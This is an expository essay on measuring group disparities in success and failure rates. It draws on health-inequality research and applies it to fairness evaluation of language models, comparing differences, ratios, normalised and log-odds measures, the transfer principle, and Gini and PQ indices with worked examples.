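Harper, King and colleagues (2010) argue in *Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Inequalities* that the choice between a difference and a ratio is partly a moral one. They start with prostate cancer deaths in the United States. Between 1990 and 2005, the death rate fell by 24 per 100,000 among Black men and by 13 among white men, so the difference between the rates shrank from 42.3 to 31.3. But the white rate fell by a larger percentage (36.4% against 30.8%), so the ratio of Black to white deaths rose from 2.18 to 2.38. Harper and colleagues say that studies often report only the ratio and conclude that the inequality grew.

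They then imagine an intervention that cuts the 2005 rates from 54 to 2.2 for Black men and from 22.7 to 1.0 for white men. Almost nobody in either group would die of the disease, but the ratio would still be slightly higher than in 1990.

When an outcome gets worse for everyone, the difference between groups can grow while the ratio shrinks. Between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, obesity rose from 13.8 to 24.1 percent among less educated American men and from 8.6 to 17.1 percent among more educated men. The difference grew from 5.2 to 7.0 percentage points, while the ratio fell from 1.60 to 1.41.

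Harper and colleagues conclude that using the ratio alone implicitly endorses strict egalitarianism, in which equality matters in itself, whatever happens to people's health. In their view, also looking at the difference makes room for other considerations, such as whether both groups gained.

Asada (2010), in *On the Choice of Absolute or Relative Inequality Measures*, disagrees that choosing between absolute and relative measures is a choice about whether equality matters independently of everything else. This is because someone who cares only about inequality can use either kind of measure to describe a single population, and when an analyst compares several populations, the level of health in each group nearly always affects the result with both kinds.

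I think Asada's objection is right about the difference, which carries no more information about overall levels than the ratio does.

Success rates of 0.90 and 0.70 differ by 0.20, and so do rates of 0.30 and 0.10, so readers need the group scores to tell whether both groups gained. The examples from Harper and colleagues show only that, when a disparity is measured as both a difference and a ratio, it can grow by one measure but not by the other.

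The conflict in both examples also depends on counting the bad outcome. If we instead count men who did not die of prostate cancer, the ratio of the white rate to the Black rate fell from 1.00042 to 1.00031. If we count men who were not obese, the ratio of the more educated rate to the less educated rate rose from 1.06 to 1.09. Both ratios now move in the same direction as the differences, so part of the apparent conflict between differences and ratios is between the ratio for the bad outcome and the ratio for the good one.

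### Two descriptions of the same rate

A rate lies between 0 and 1, so "90 percent right" and "10 percent wrong" describe the same result equally well. The difference between two groups is the same size in both descriptions, but relative measures change, sometimes enough to reverse the ranking of models by disparity. This problem doesn't arise for income, which has no upper limit from which to measure a shortfall.

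| | Model A | Model B | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.860 | 0.818 | 0.978 |
| Average failure rate | 0.140 | 0.182 | 0.022 |
| Standard deviation, either way | 0.080 | 0.088 | 0.016 |
| Coefficient of variation, successes | 0.093 | 0.108 | 0.016 |
| Coefficient of variation, failures | 0.571 | 0.485 | 0.727 |
| Ratio of highest to lowest, successes | 1.29 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| Ratio of highest to lowest, failures | 3.00 | 2.64 | 5.00 |

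Model B is the most unequal when the coefficient of variation is computed on successes, followed by A and then D. The order reverses when it is computed on failures. The coefficient is the standard deviation divided by the average, and only the average changes between successes and failures. For Model D, the average falls from 0.978 to 0.022, which makes the coefficient 44 times larger. The coefficient becomes about 6 times larger for A and about 4.5 times larger for B. Model C has equal scores, so its coefficient is 0 either way.

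Health researchers ran into this problem with real data. Clarke, Gerdtham and colleagues (2002), in *On the measurement of relative and absolute income-related health inequality*, compared Sweden and Australia using the concentration index, which measures how strongly health is concentrated among richer or poorer people, and pointed out that the index is sensitive to whether the researcher measures health or illness. *Quantifying Inequalities in Childhood Immunization Using Summary Measures of Health Inequality* covers 92 countries and two indicators, the share of children with a third dose of the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine and the share with no dose. Inequality between regions within countries was generally greater for the third dose in absolute terms, but greater for the share with no dose in relative terms. Some children get one or two doses, so the two shares don't add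 up to 1 and this is not purely a case of relabelling. The cause is similar, though, because a small denominator makes a small absolute difference large in relative terms.

An evaluator therefore has three options, not two, when scores have both a lower and an upper limit. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Health Inequality Measurements* (Kjellsson, Gerdtham and Petrie, 2015) calls them absolute, attainment-relative and shortfall-relative measures, each with its own value judgment. It warns that an analyst can easily present whichever one supports a chosen conclusion. For Model D, the developer could truthfully report that the best-served group succeeds only 1.04 times as often as the worst-served group, and a critic could just as truthfully report that the worst-served group gets five times as many wrong answers.

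The simplest precaution is to choose either successes or failures and count the same one throughout, as *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* recommends when decision-makers compare relative inequality between two situations. The four-fifths rule in US hiring, for example, always compares selection rates, not rejection rates. A fixed choice prevents an analyst from switching after seeing the results, but the initial choice still decides which model looks worse. Counting whichever outcome is rarer would not help much either, because the measure would switch from successes to failures as a series of models passed 50 percent accuracy.

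### Statistics that give the same order both ways

Mirror consistency rules out this kind of reversal. The range satisfies it because switching to failures swaps the highest and lowest groups without changing the distance between them:

$$(1-\min_k y_k)-(1-\max_k y_k)=\max_k y_k-\min_k y_k.$$

The standard deviation satisfies it because the switch only changes the sign of each group's deviation from the average, and squaring removes the sign.

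Relative measures fail because they can rank the same disparities differently on successes and failures. Success rates of (0.80, 0.40) and (0.40, 0.20) both have a ratio of 2. The corresponding failure rates are (0.20, 0.60), with a ratio of 3, and (0.60, 0.80), with a ratio of 1.33. If the 0.40 in the first pair rises to 0.41, that pair becomes slightly more equal than the second on successes, with a ratio of 1.95, but remains far more unequal on failures, with a ratio of 2.95. The ranking also reverses under any other continuous measure that satisfies scale invariance and the transfer principle.

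Erreygers (2009), in *Can a single indicator measure both attainment and shortfall inequality?*, looked for measures that have exactly the same value for successes and failures, and found two. One is the absolute Gini index, which is the ordinary Gini index multiplied by the average score. The other is the variance, which is related to the coefficient of variation.

Lambert and Zheng (2010), in *On the Consistent Measurement of Attainment and Shortfall Inequality*, thought that this condition might be too strong and required only the same ranking. Even so, they proved that no relative measure passes, and neither does any measure based on the compromises between absolute and relative inequality that they examined. Absolute measures can pass, but not all of them do. For measures of the form

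$$I(y)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_k u(y_k-\bar y),$$

where $u$ is a smooth function that curves upwards, the ranking is consistent only if $u(z)=u(-z)$. In other words, a group 0.10 above the average must add as much to the total as a group 0.10 below it.

Among decomposable measures, only the variance is mirror consistent, so the generalised entropy index is not. At $\alpha = 2$, it reverses the order of A, B and D, as the coefficient of variation does.

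The other drawback involves transfer sensitivity, an axiom that says a transfer between two low-scoring groups must reduce inequality more than an equal transfer between two high-scoring groups the same distance apart. Lambert and Zheng proved that no measure of the form above can satisfy both this axiom and mirror consistency. The groups with the lowest success rates have the highest failure rates, so a formula that gives extra weight to low numbers emphasises the worst-served groups when applied to success rates and the best-served groups when applied to failure rates.

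Permanyer, Seth and Yalonetzky (2025), in *Inequality Measurement for Bounded Variables*, then showed that Lambert and Zheng's condition is no weaker than Erreygers's. A measure $I$ can rank every pair of lists consistently only if it gives each list the same value on successes and on failures. To see why, let $y$ be a list of success rates and $y^S$ the corresponding list of failure rates. If $I(y)\le I(y^S)$, consistency requires the same ranking after both lists switch to failures. The switch turns $y$ into $y^S$ and $y^S$ into $y$, so $I(y^S)\le I(y)$. The two values must therefore be equal, and the same argument works if $I(y)\ge I(y^S)$.

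An evaluator can quickly test an unfamiliar statistic by computing it on a list of success rates and on the matching failure rates. If the two values differ, the statistic is not mirror consistent. If they agree, the evaluator still has to check that the formula gives equal values for every list.

Bosmans (2016), in *Consistent comparisons of attainment and shortfall inequality*, argues that the condition is too strong. It is reasonable to require that successes and failures give the same ranking, but Bosmans sees no need to use the same formula for both. For example, the distance from the average success rate down to that of the worst-served group is 0.160 for Model A and 0.108 for Model B. The same formula applied to failure rates measures the distance from the average down to the best-served group, which is 0.040 for A and 0.072 for B, so the order reverses. It is sensible to measure up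 from the average failure rate to the worst-served group instead, which gives 0.160 and 0.108 again.

The objection is convincing for statistics like this one, where both formulas describe the same group's disadvantage, but less convincing for relative measures. One evaluator can compute the Gini index on success rates and use an adjusted formula to get the same values from failure rates. Another can start with the Gini index on failure rates and adjust the formula for successes. Each pair of formulas is consistent, but the two evaluators still disagree about whether Model D is the most equal of the three models or the most unequal.

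### Dividing by the largest possible inequality

Absolute measures have a different weakness near the limits of the scale. If a model's average success rate is 0.978, its groups cannot be very far apart, because none can score above 1. A smaller range or standard deviation may therefore reflect a higher average instead of more even treatment. In a 2022 working paper, Permanyer, Seth and Yalonetzky call this the boundary problem. They propose dividing the measured inequality by the largest inequality possible at the same average.

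For the standard deviation, the largest possible value is easy to derive. Every rate $y_k$ lies between 0 and 1, so $y_k^2\le y_k$. Writing $\mu$ for the average score $\bar y$,

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{K}\sum_k y_k^2-\mu^2\le \mu-\mu^2=\mu(1-\mu).$$

The two sides are equal only when every group scores exactly 0 or 1. The normalised standard deviation is therefore

$$\sigma^*=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}}.$$

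The statistic $\sigma/\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$ runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 for the most unequal case. Swapping successes and failures swaps $\mu$ and $1-\mu$, so the value stays the same. It is also the geometric mean of the two coefficients of variation, $\sigma/\mu$ for successes and $\sigma/(1-\mu)$ for failures, so it is a compromise between measuring disparity relative to the success rate and relative to the failure rate.

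The largest possible standard deviation is 0.347 at Model A's average and 0.386 at Model B's. Dividing each model's standard deviation by its maximum gives 0.231 for A, 0.229 for B and 0.109 for D. By this measure A is slightly more unequal than B, although B has the larger plain standard deviation (0.088 against 0.080). The difference between 0.231 and 0.229 is tiny, and with scores estimated from a real test it could easily be due to chance.

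Those figures allow for any number of groups. With exactly five groups, scores of only 0 and 1 cannot average 0.86. The most unequal list with that average is (1, 1, 1, 1, 0.30). Permanyer and colleagues give a second version of the formula for a fixed number of groups, which takes the inequality of such lists as the maximum, and it puts the models in a different order.

| | Model A | Model B | Model D |
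|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.080 | 0.088 | 0.016 |
| Normalised, any number of groups | 0.231 | 0.229 | 0.109 |
| Normalised, exactly five groups | 0.286 | 0.242 | 0.364 |
| Normalised Gini index, any number of groups | 0.266 | 0.290 | 0.372 |

Fixing the number of groups changes Model D from the most equal of the three models to the most unequal. Its average is so close to 1 that the most unequal list possible is (1, 1, 1, 1, 0.89), and its actual scores are more than a third of the way from perfect equality to that list. The fixed-number version violates the replication principle, so an evaluator who compares tests with different numbers of groups needs the version that doesn't fix the number.

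D is also the most unequal by the normalised Gini index, even without fixing the number of groups. This index is the absolute Gini index divided by $\mu(1-\mu)$, not by its square root. When the average is close to 1, it nearly equals the ordinary Gini index on failure rates. An evaluator who normalises therefore still has to choose which measure to normalise, and for these models that choice reverses the entire order.

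The method can also change how a historical trend looks. Permanyer and colleagues applied it to child survival in 201 countries between 1950 and 2015. The average share of children surviving to age five rose from 0.80 to 0.97, and both the standard deviation and the coefficient of variation across countries fell throughout. But the normalised standard deviation stayed about level until nearly 1990, then fell. Until then, the countries had become more alike at roughly the rate required by the average's approach to its maximum of 1.

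Hepatitis B vaccination is a harder test because average coverage across 152 countries rose from 0.04 in 1990 to 0.88 in 2012, almost the whole scale. The coefficient of variation fell steadily. The standard deviation rose until coverage was about halfway up the scale and then fell. The normalised standard deviation was stable at first and fell later. Some widening is almost unavoidable as coverage rises from zero, unless every country advances together, but someone who looked only at the standard deviation might have concluded that the early vaccination campaigns made countries more unequal.

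The same reasoning applies to successive versions of a language model. As accuracy approaches 100 percent for most groups, the range has to shrink, and a normalised measure can show whether the gaps have closed faster than they had to because of the ceiling. This helps explain a trend, but a normalised measure may not be the right one for judging harm. If every score in Model A rises by 0.05, its normalised standard deviation rises from 0.231 to 0.280, even though group 3 still gets 20 extra wrong answers per hundred requests.

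Permanyer and colleagues describe their measures as satisfying both scale and translation invariance. This is consistent with the earlier proof because they move the limits of the scale along with the scores. Converting proportions to percentages leaves the measure unchanged, as it should, because the upper limit changes from 1 to 100. A real improvement of 0.05 for every group leaves the limits at 0 and 1, so the measure changes.

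### Are all the most unequal cases equally bad?

Dividing by the maximum gives every maximally unequal case the same value, a requirement that Permanyer and colleagues call the maximality principle. For example, if models serve each of 100 equally sized groups either perfectly or not at all, a model that serves one group and fails 99 gets the same value as a model that serves 99 and fails one.

Permanyer and colleagues defend the principle by pointing out that in both cases no transfer from a worse-off group to a better-off one could make the scores more unequal. They also argue that because measures of inequality give the same value to every perfectly equal list, whether its scores are high or low, it seems natural to treat the opposite extreme the same way. They borrow a comparison from the philosopher Larry Temkin, in which two judges who take bribes in every case may be equally corrupt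 even if one has heard fewer cases.

The analogy with perfect equality is not decisive, because the number of groups that can complain that another does better is always zero when all groups score the same, but depends on the average in the most unequal cases. Temkin and the economist Gary Fields both considered what should happen to inequality as people move one by one from a worse-off group to a better-off one. Inequality might rise throughout, because the people left behind become more isolated, or fall throughout, because fewer people are badly off. Temkin also thought that it could rise and then fall, while Fields thought that it could fall and then rise. Under the maximality principle, inequality stays constant, which matches none of these patterns.

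A similar disagreement affects the concentration index. The Wagstaff index is a corrected version with a fixed range. Contoyannis, Hurley and Walli-Attaei (2022) explain in *When the technical is also normative* that it suits an analyst who thinks the largest attainable inequality causes the same loss of welfare at any average level of health. The Erreygers index uses a different idea of the most unequal society. According to *A decade of conditional cash transfer programs for reproductive health in India*, the two indices give the same value only when half the population uses the health service in question.

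Analysts often leave this issue out of their reports. Contoyannis and colleagues reviewed studies from 2015 to 2017 and found 40 that applied an index from this family to a bounded measure of health. Half acknowledged that the limits could change the range of the index, and only two reported their estimates alongside the smallest and largest possible values. An evaluator who uses a normalised statistic can avoid this omission by also publishing the plain standard deviation, the average and the maximum used as the divisor.

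### Log-odds gaps

Another way to treat successes and failures alike is to convert each rate to odds. A success rate of $p$ has odds of $p/(1-p)$, so 0.90 has odds of 9 to 1. The log-odds gap between two groups is

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

Switching from successes to failures turns each group's odds into their reciprocal, which reverses the sign of the gap in log odds but leaves its size unchanged. Popham makes this point in the letter *Re: Lies, Damned Lies, and Health Inequality Measurements*, a reply to Kjellsson, Gerdtham and Petrie. The odds ratio is a relative measure already in wide use, and its trend is the same whether researchers study successes or failures. This doesn't contradict the results of Lambert and Zheng, because the odds ratio is not scale invariant in their sense. Doubling success rates of 0.40 and 0.20 leaves their ratio at 2 but raises their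 odds ratio from 2.7 to 6.

The log-odds gap between the best and worst groups is 1.65 for Model D, 1.35 for A and 1.20 for B. D ranks as the most unequal model, although its range is only 0.04, because log-odds give so much weight to changes near 0 and 1. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 counts as about the same improvement as going from 0.50 to 0.67, since each roughly doubles the odds, but the first prevents one wrong answer in a hundred and the second prevents 17.

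Popham's table shows that the odds ratio can change when another measure of disparity stays the same. It starts with two groups whose life expectancies, out of a maximum of 100 years, give an odds ratio of 1.71. If both groups gain the same number of years, the odds ratio falls to 1.49. If both gain the same percentage of years lived, it rises to 2.25, and if both groups' shortfalls from 100 years shrink by the same percentage, it falls to 1.31. The odds ratio is therefore another benchmark for an unchanged disparity rather than a neutral point among the existing ones.

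We can compare the benchmarks using the model whose better-served group improved from 80 to 90 percent and whose other group started at 60 percent.

| What the evaluator wants to keep constant | Success rate the other group needs |
|---|---|
| Ratio of success rates | 67.5% |
| Difference | 70.0% |
| Normalised standard deviation, any number of groups | 73.1% |
| Odds ratio | 77.1% |
| Ratio of failure rates | 80.0% |

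Before anyone sees the scores, an evaluator can ask this question of the people who will use the results. If they care about how many extra wrong answers the worse-served group gets, the natural choices are 70 percent as the answer and the difference as the measure. If they think that halving one group's errors means the other group's errors should be halved too, they should use the ratio of failure rates and accept that it will not be mirror consistent.

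Odds ratios also have a problem that statisticians call non-collapsibility: even if the odds ratio is the same on every kind of task, it can change when an evaluator combines them. Suppose one group scores 0.90 on easy tasks and 0.50 on hard ones, while another scores 0.75 and 0.25. The odds ratio is 3 on each kind of task. If each group's requests are half easy and half hard, the overall scores are 0.70 and 0.50, and the odds ratio is 2.33. The difference in scores is 0.15 on easy tasks and 0.25 on hard ones, and the overall difference is their average, 0.20.

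Finally, the log-odds are infinite for a group that scores 0 or 1, which can easily happen when a strong model answers a short list of prompts. Evaluators can make them finite by adding a small number to the counts of successes and failures, but the result then depends on that number. For a group with 100 correct answers out of 100, adding 0.5 to each count gives odds of 201 to 1, while adding 1 gives 101 to 1. That choice changes the log-odds gap by 0.69, more than half of Model B's gap.

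## How much the groups in the middle should count

After choosing between differences and ratios, an evaluator has to decide how much, if at all, to count the groups between the best and the worst. Suppose Model E serves one group well, one badly and three in between, while Model F serves two well, two badly and one in between.

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Group scores | 0.90, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.70 |
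| Plain average | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Range | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Ratio of highest to lowest | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Largest deviation from the mean | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Worst-group score | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Mean absolute deviation | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Variance | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Gini index | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Both models average 0.80, so dividing by the average cannot change how they rank. The range, the ratio, the largest deviation and the worst-group score are the same for both. But Model F's variance is twice as high as the other model's, and its Gini index is 50% higher.

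### The transfer principle

The transfer principle requires measured inequality to fall when part of a better-off group's score moves to a worse-off group. Moving 0.10 from one of Model F's groups at 0.90 to one of its groups at 0.70 puts both at 0.80, which produces Model E's list. Any statistic that satisfies the principle must therefore rate F as more unequal than E.

The idea comes from Pigou, who reasoned in *The Economics of Welfare* that moving income from a rich person to a poor person of similar temperament increases total satisfaction, because the money then meets more urgent wants. In *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*, Dalton (1920) turned this into a test for inequality formulas. Dalton assumed that people's welfare adds up, that everyone gets the same welfare from the same income, and that each extra unit of income adds less welfare than the one before. Under these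 assumptions, a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one reduces inequality as long as it is smaller than the gap between their incomes, and reduces it most when it is half the gap, as in the move from F to E.

With only two people, everyone can agree on what "less unequal" means. Pigou noted that the phrase is ambiguous for larger groups. Dalton extended the principle to any number of people by requiring that a transfer narrowing the gap between any two of them reduce inequality in the whole population. Much of the later disagreement is about this extension from two people to many.

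Dalton also pointed out that the principle only applies when two distributions have the same total and the same number of people, and even then it doesn't rank every pair. *Does the Gini index represent people's views on inequality?* (Aymeric and Magdalou, 2024) restates a theorem that gives a simple test for whether it ranks a given pair. The test compares running totals of the two models' scores, added from the worst group to the best. If one model's running total is never lower than the other's and is higher at least once, a series of transfers can turn the other model's scores into that model's scores. The totals are 0.70, 1.50, 2.30, 3.10 and 4.00 for E, and 0.70, 1.40, 2.20, 3.10 and 4.00 for F, so E is more equal under the principle.

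Models A and B have different averages, so this check requires adjusting their scores first. Dividing each score by its model's average gives running totals of 0.81, 1.86, 2.91, 3.95 and 5 for A, and 0.87, 1.74, 2.82, 3.91 and 5 for B. B's total is higher after one group, and A's is higher after two, three and four. (A Lorenz curve plots the same totals as shares.) Subtracting the averages instead gives the same pattern. The transfer principle therefore does not determine whether one group at 0.70 is worse than two at 0.71, and statistics that satisfy it can disagree.

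### Which statistics pass

The range fails because transfers among the middle groups leave it unchanged. The mean absolute deviation has a less obvious flaw, which led Dalton to call it a bad measure. It doesn't change when both parties to a transfer are on the same side of the mean. For example, it wouldn't change if people just below the average income paid for a pension for the poor. In Model F, if one of the two groups at 0.70 lost 0.05 and the other gained it, the scores would be 0.90, 0.90, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.65. The worst group would be worse off, but the mean absolute deviation would still be 0.08. The variance would rise from 0.008 to 0.009.

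The variance always passes. If a group at $x$ gives an amount $h$ to a group at $y$, the variance falls by

$$\frac{2h}{K}\,(x-y-h),$$

which is positive whenever the transfer is smaller than the gap. From F to E, this is $\frac{0.2}{5}\times 0.1=0.004$. The Gini index passes because the transfer narrows the gap between the two groups, while their combined distance from any other group stays the same or shrinks. The generalised entropy index passes for every value of $\alpha$, because it averages a function that curves upwards, and moving two scores closer together lowers the average of such a function.

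The variance of logarithms, a common measure of relative spread, can rise when two groups' rates move closer together, even if their average stays the same. Suppose a model's failure rates for five groups are 0.30, 0.20, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. If the two highest rates both moved to 0.25, the variance of the logarithms would rise from 2.47 to 2.49. The logarithm of 0.20 rises by more than the logarithm of 0.30 falls, so the pair's average on the log scale moves further from the other three groups. This can happen only if the higher of the two rates is more than about 2.7 times the geometric mean of all the rates. Success rates cannot exceed 1, so the problem cannot arise when their geometric mean is above 0.37, but it can arise with the failure rates of a strong model.

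The table below shows these results alongside the other axioms. All ten statistics satisfy anonymity, and all satisfy the replication principle as long as the variances divide by $K$ and not $K-1$. "Weak" means that a transfer never makes the statistic worse but may leave it unchanged.

| Statistic | Transfer principle | Scale invariance | Translation invariance | Decomposability | Mirror consistency |
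|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Weak | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ratio of highest to lowest | Weak | Yes | No | No | No |
| Largest deviation from the mean | Weak | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mean absolute deviation | Weak | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Variance | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coefficient of variation | Yes | Yes | No | Only its square | No |
| Gini index | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Generalised entropy index | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
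| Variance of logarithms | No | Yes | No | Only around geometric means | No |
| Worst-group score | Weak | No | No | No | Only if failures use the highest rate |

No row can have "Yes" in every column, because a statistic that satisfies the transfer principle can't have both invariances. The variance comes closest, but it gives no extra weight to the worst-served groups.

In *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures*, Tsang and Shehadeh (2022) compared eight measures based on deviations and proved that, with more than three groups, only two pairs are equivalent. The range equals the largest gap between any two groups. The largest deviation from the mean, multiplied by the number of groups, equals the largest total distance from one group to all the others. Switching between the measures in any other pair can change which option looks fairest.

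### Whether gaps at the bottom or the top count most

Statistics that satisfy the transfer principle still differ in how much they respond to each transfer. In the generalised entropy index, the response depends on the groups' scores and on $\alpha$. For example, a small transfer from a group at 0.30 to one at 0.20 can have a different effect from an equal transfer from a group at 0.90 to one at 0.80. At $\alpha=0$, the transfer between the low scorers lowers the index 12 times as much as the other. At $\alpha=1$, it lowers the index 3.4 times as much, and at $\alpha=2$ the two transfers have the same effect. At $\alpha=3$, the transfer between the high scorers lowers the index 3.4 times as much.

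In the Gini index, the effect of a transfer depends on rank. The index belongs to a family called the extended Gini, which gives the $i$-th worst group the weight

$$w_i=\left(\frac{K-i+1}{K}\right)^{\eta}-\left(\frac{K-i}{K}\right)^{\eta}$$

and measures inequality as $1-\frac{1}{\bar y}\sum_i w_i\,y_{(i)}$, where $y_{(i)}$ is that group's score. The ordinary Gini has $\eta=2$. With five groups, its weights are 0.36, 0.28, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.04 from worst to best. Each step in rank changes the weight by 0.08, so a transfer from the best group to the worst counts four times as much as an equal transfer between neighbours, whether the neighbours are at the top or the bottom. Raising $\eta$ shifts weight towards the worst group, which has 74 percent of it at $\eta=6$.

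| Statistic, on success rates | Model A | Model B | More unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised entropy, $\alpha=2$ | 0.0043 | 0.0058 | B |
| Generalised entropy, $\alpha=0$ | 0.0048 | 0.0060 | B |
| Generalised entropy, $\alpha=-10$ | 0.0098 | 0.0082 | A |
| Extended Gini, $\eta=2$ | 0.037 | 0.053 | B |
| Extended Gini, $\eta=4$ | 0.091 | 0.104 | B |
| Extended Gini, $\eta=6$ | 0.125 | 0.122 | A |

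Model A becomes the more unequal model only when $\alpha$ falls below about −6 or $\eta$ rises above about 5.6. Choosing among the usual values of $\alpha$, from 0 to 2, makes little difference here because every score is between 0.81 and 1.09 times its model's average, and the members of the entropy family behave almost alike over such a narrow range. An evaluator who picks $\alpha=0$ to favour the worst-off may therefore give them much less priority than expected.

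Failure rates are more spread out relative to their average, so changing $\alpha$ within its ordinary range can change which model comes out as more unequal. Model A is more unequal at $\alpha=2$ (0.163 against 0.117) and barely more unequal at $\alpha=0$ (0.117 against 0.116), but Model B is more unequal at $\alpha=-1$ (0.122 against 0.107). An evaluator who counts failures also has to raise $\alpha$, not lower it, to give the worst-served groups more weight.

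### Replacing the range in experiments

Sheng, Zhang and Diao (2025), in *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective*, propose replacing the range with a measure of sparsity, which is high when a few numbers in a list make up most of the total. They compare the range, which they call the maximum pairwise difference, with the Gini index and the newer PQ index on six properties from the sparsity literature.

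| Property | Requirement | Range | Gini and PQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | A transfer from a higher entry to a lower one reduces the measure. | No | Yes |
| Scaling | Multiplying every entry by the same factor changes nothing. | No | Yes |
| Rising tide | Adding the same amount to every entry reduces the measure, unless all are equal. | No | Yes |
| Cloning | Duplicating the list changes nothing. | Yes | Yes |
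| Bill Gates | Once one entry is large enough, raising it further increases the measure. | Yes | Yes |
| Babies | Adding an entry of zero increases the measure. | No | Yes |

Passing only two of the six tests makes the range look worse than it is. Its failure on the Robin Hood test, which is the transfer principle, matters to anyone who cares about the middle groups. But it fails the scaling and rising tide tests only because it is an absolute measure, and whether to use an absolute measure is a value judgment. It fails the babies test only when some group already scores zero.

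The version of the PQ index in their main experiments is

$$I(y)=1-\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\,\frac{\sum_k y_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k y_k^2}}.$$

This simplifies to $1-1/\sqrt{1+c^2}$, where $c$ is the coefficient of variation. It always rises with $c$, so it ranks models in the same order as the coefficient of variation and the entropy index at $\alpha=2$. Models A and B get 0.0043 and 0.0058, the same as their entropy values to four decimal places.

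Sheng and colleagues also prove bounds that link the three measures. With $\lVert y\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_k y_k^2}$,

$$\text{Gini}\le\frac{K\cdot\text{range}}{2\lVert y\rVert},\qquad \text{range}\le 2\lVert y\rVert\sqrt{2I},\qquad I\le\text{Gini}.$$

If one measure is close to zero, the others must be small too, but the bounds are too loose to predict a ranking. For Model A, the range of 0.20 implies only that the Gini index is at most 0.26, while its actual value is 0.037. Conversely, a Gini index of 0.037 implies only that the range is at most 1.05, which is true of any set of success rates.

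The experiments used standard datasets, such as census records for predicting income, and several algorithms that trade some accuracy for smaller group gaps. When Sheng and colleagues replaced the range with the PQ index, the trade-off curves mostly kept their shape, and the algorithm with the best curves on the range also had the best curves on the PQ index. Using the Gini index instead of the PQ index made almost no difference. This evidence is weakened because several of the datasets have only two groups, and therefore no middle groups, though two of the classification datasets have five.

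In a simulation, Sheng and colleagues spaced the groups' rates evenly between two fixed ends 0.4 apart, then added more groups in between. For a model without any correction, the range stayed level while the PQ index fell. The variance of evenly spaced rates also falls, from 0.040 with two groups to 0.014 with fifty, although the groups at the ends are treated exactly as before.

The correction algorithms also looked more successful on the PQ index. With many groups, they seemed to balance the predictions for most groups but fail for a few, which kept the range high but barely affected the PQ index. Sheng and colleagues count this low sensitivity to a few groups as robustness, and it is useful if the extreme groups are small and their scores unreliable. But if those groups really do get bad service, the PQ index hides the problem the evaluation was supposed to find.

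The PQ index becomes unstable when some scores are negative or close to zero, so in some tests the researchers replaced each score $y$ with $e^y$. This also changes what the index measures. Adding a constant to every original score multiplies every transformed score by the same factor, which leaves the index unchanged. The transformed index is therefore translation invariant in the original scores and no longer scale invariant, which makes it an absolute measure rather than a relative one.

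### Does the principle make sense for accuracy?

Although accuracy cannot be transferred from one group to another, a developer can still use the principle to compare possible releases, such as E and F. These differ by exactly the imagined transfer, so by the principle, F treats the groups less equally.

But Dalton's argument for the principle doesn't carry over so easily, because it relied on each extra unit of income being worth less than the one before. A wrong answer to a medical question may do as much harm to someone in a group that scores 0.90 as to someone in a group that scores 0.70. If harm depends only on the number of wrong answers and the groups are equally large, E and F do the same harm, because both get a fifth of all requests wrong. Dalton's argument works only if each wrong answer does more harm when wrong answers are more frequent, for example because people who get a wrong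 answer three times in ten have to check everything or stop using the model.

A different argument relies on comparisons between groups. In Model E, only one pair of groups is 0.20 apart, while in Model F four pairs are. If each group has a complaint against every group that gets better service, and each complaint is as large as the gap, the complaints add up to 0.80 in E and 1.20 in F. The Gini index is based on this total. The argument requires only that it matters how many other groups are treated better and by how much, not that a wrong answer hurts more in a badly served group.

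### The case for looking only at the extremes

Aymeric and Magdalou illustrate the main objection with four people who have incomes of 1, 2, 5 and 6. If the person with 5 gives one unit to the person with 2, the incomes become 1, 3, 4 and 6. Those two people are now closer together, but the poorest person has gained nothing and is further behind the next poorest, while the richest has given up nothing. Someone could reasonably deny that inequality among the four has fallen. Moving from Model F to Model E has the same drawback, since it leaves one group alone at 0.70 where there were two.

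Wei (2025), in *Measure of Morality*, asks whether (10, 10, 10, 1) or (10, 1, 1, 1) is worse with respect to equality. Equalising (10, 1, 1, 1) would mean moving a larger share of the total, but Wei finds something especially bad about a single person bearing all of the inequality while everyone else does well. The absolute measures (range, variance and mean absolute deviation) are the same for both lists. Models A and B raise a similar question. Equalising A would mean moving 3.7 percent of its total score, compared with 5.3 percent for B, but A leaves one group alone at the bottom.

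These intuitions support paying special attention to the worst-off groups, but not necessarily ignoring the groups in the middle. Tsang and Shehadeh describe an extension of the worst-group rule that compares models by their worst-off groups, then by their second worst-off groups if those tie, and so on. It ranks Model B above Model A because B's worst group is at 0.71 and A's is at 0.70. It also ranks E above F, because their worst groups tie at 0.70 and the second worst is at 0.80 in E and 0.70 in F. Its drawback is that a tiny gain for the worst group outweighs any loss to the others.

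Chateauneuf and Moyes, whose work Aymeric and Magdalou test, instead proposed weaker versions of the transfer principle that apply only when the gains or losses are shared. In one version, if someone gains, everyone poorer must gain at least as much. In another, if someone gives, everyone richer must give at least as much. The strictest version requires both. Each of these transfers reduces the range, because it raises the lowest score or lowers the highest. The range therefore fails the full transfer principle only on transfers that change neither the lowest nor the highest score.

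### What people say when asked

Questionnaires can show whether people share the economists' view. Amiel and Cowell (1992), in *Measurement of Income Inequality*, asked students to compare distributions in numbers and in words, and found that neither the transfer principle nor decomposability had universal support. Amiel and Cowell (1996), in *Distributional Orderings and the Transfer Principle*, add that Pigou and Dalton's principle can be read in several ways, and that the reading adopted by modern theory may not match how people see inequality.

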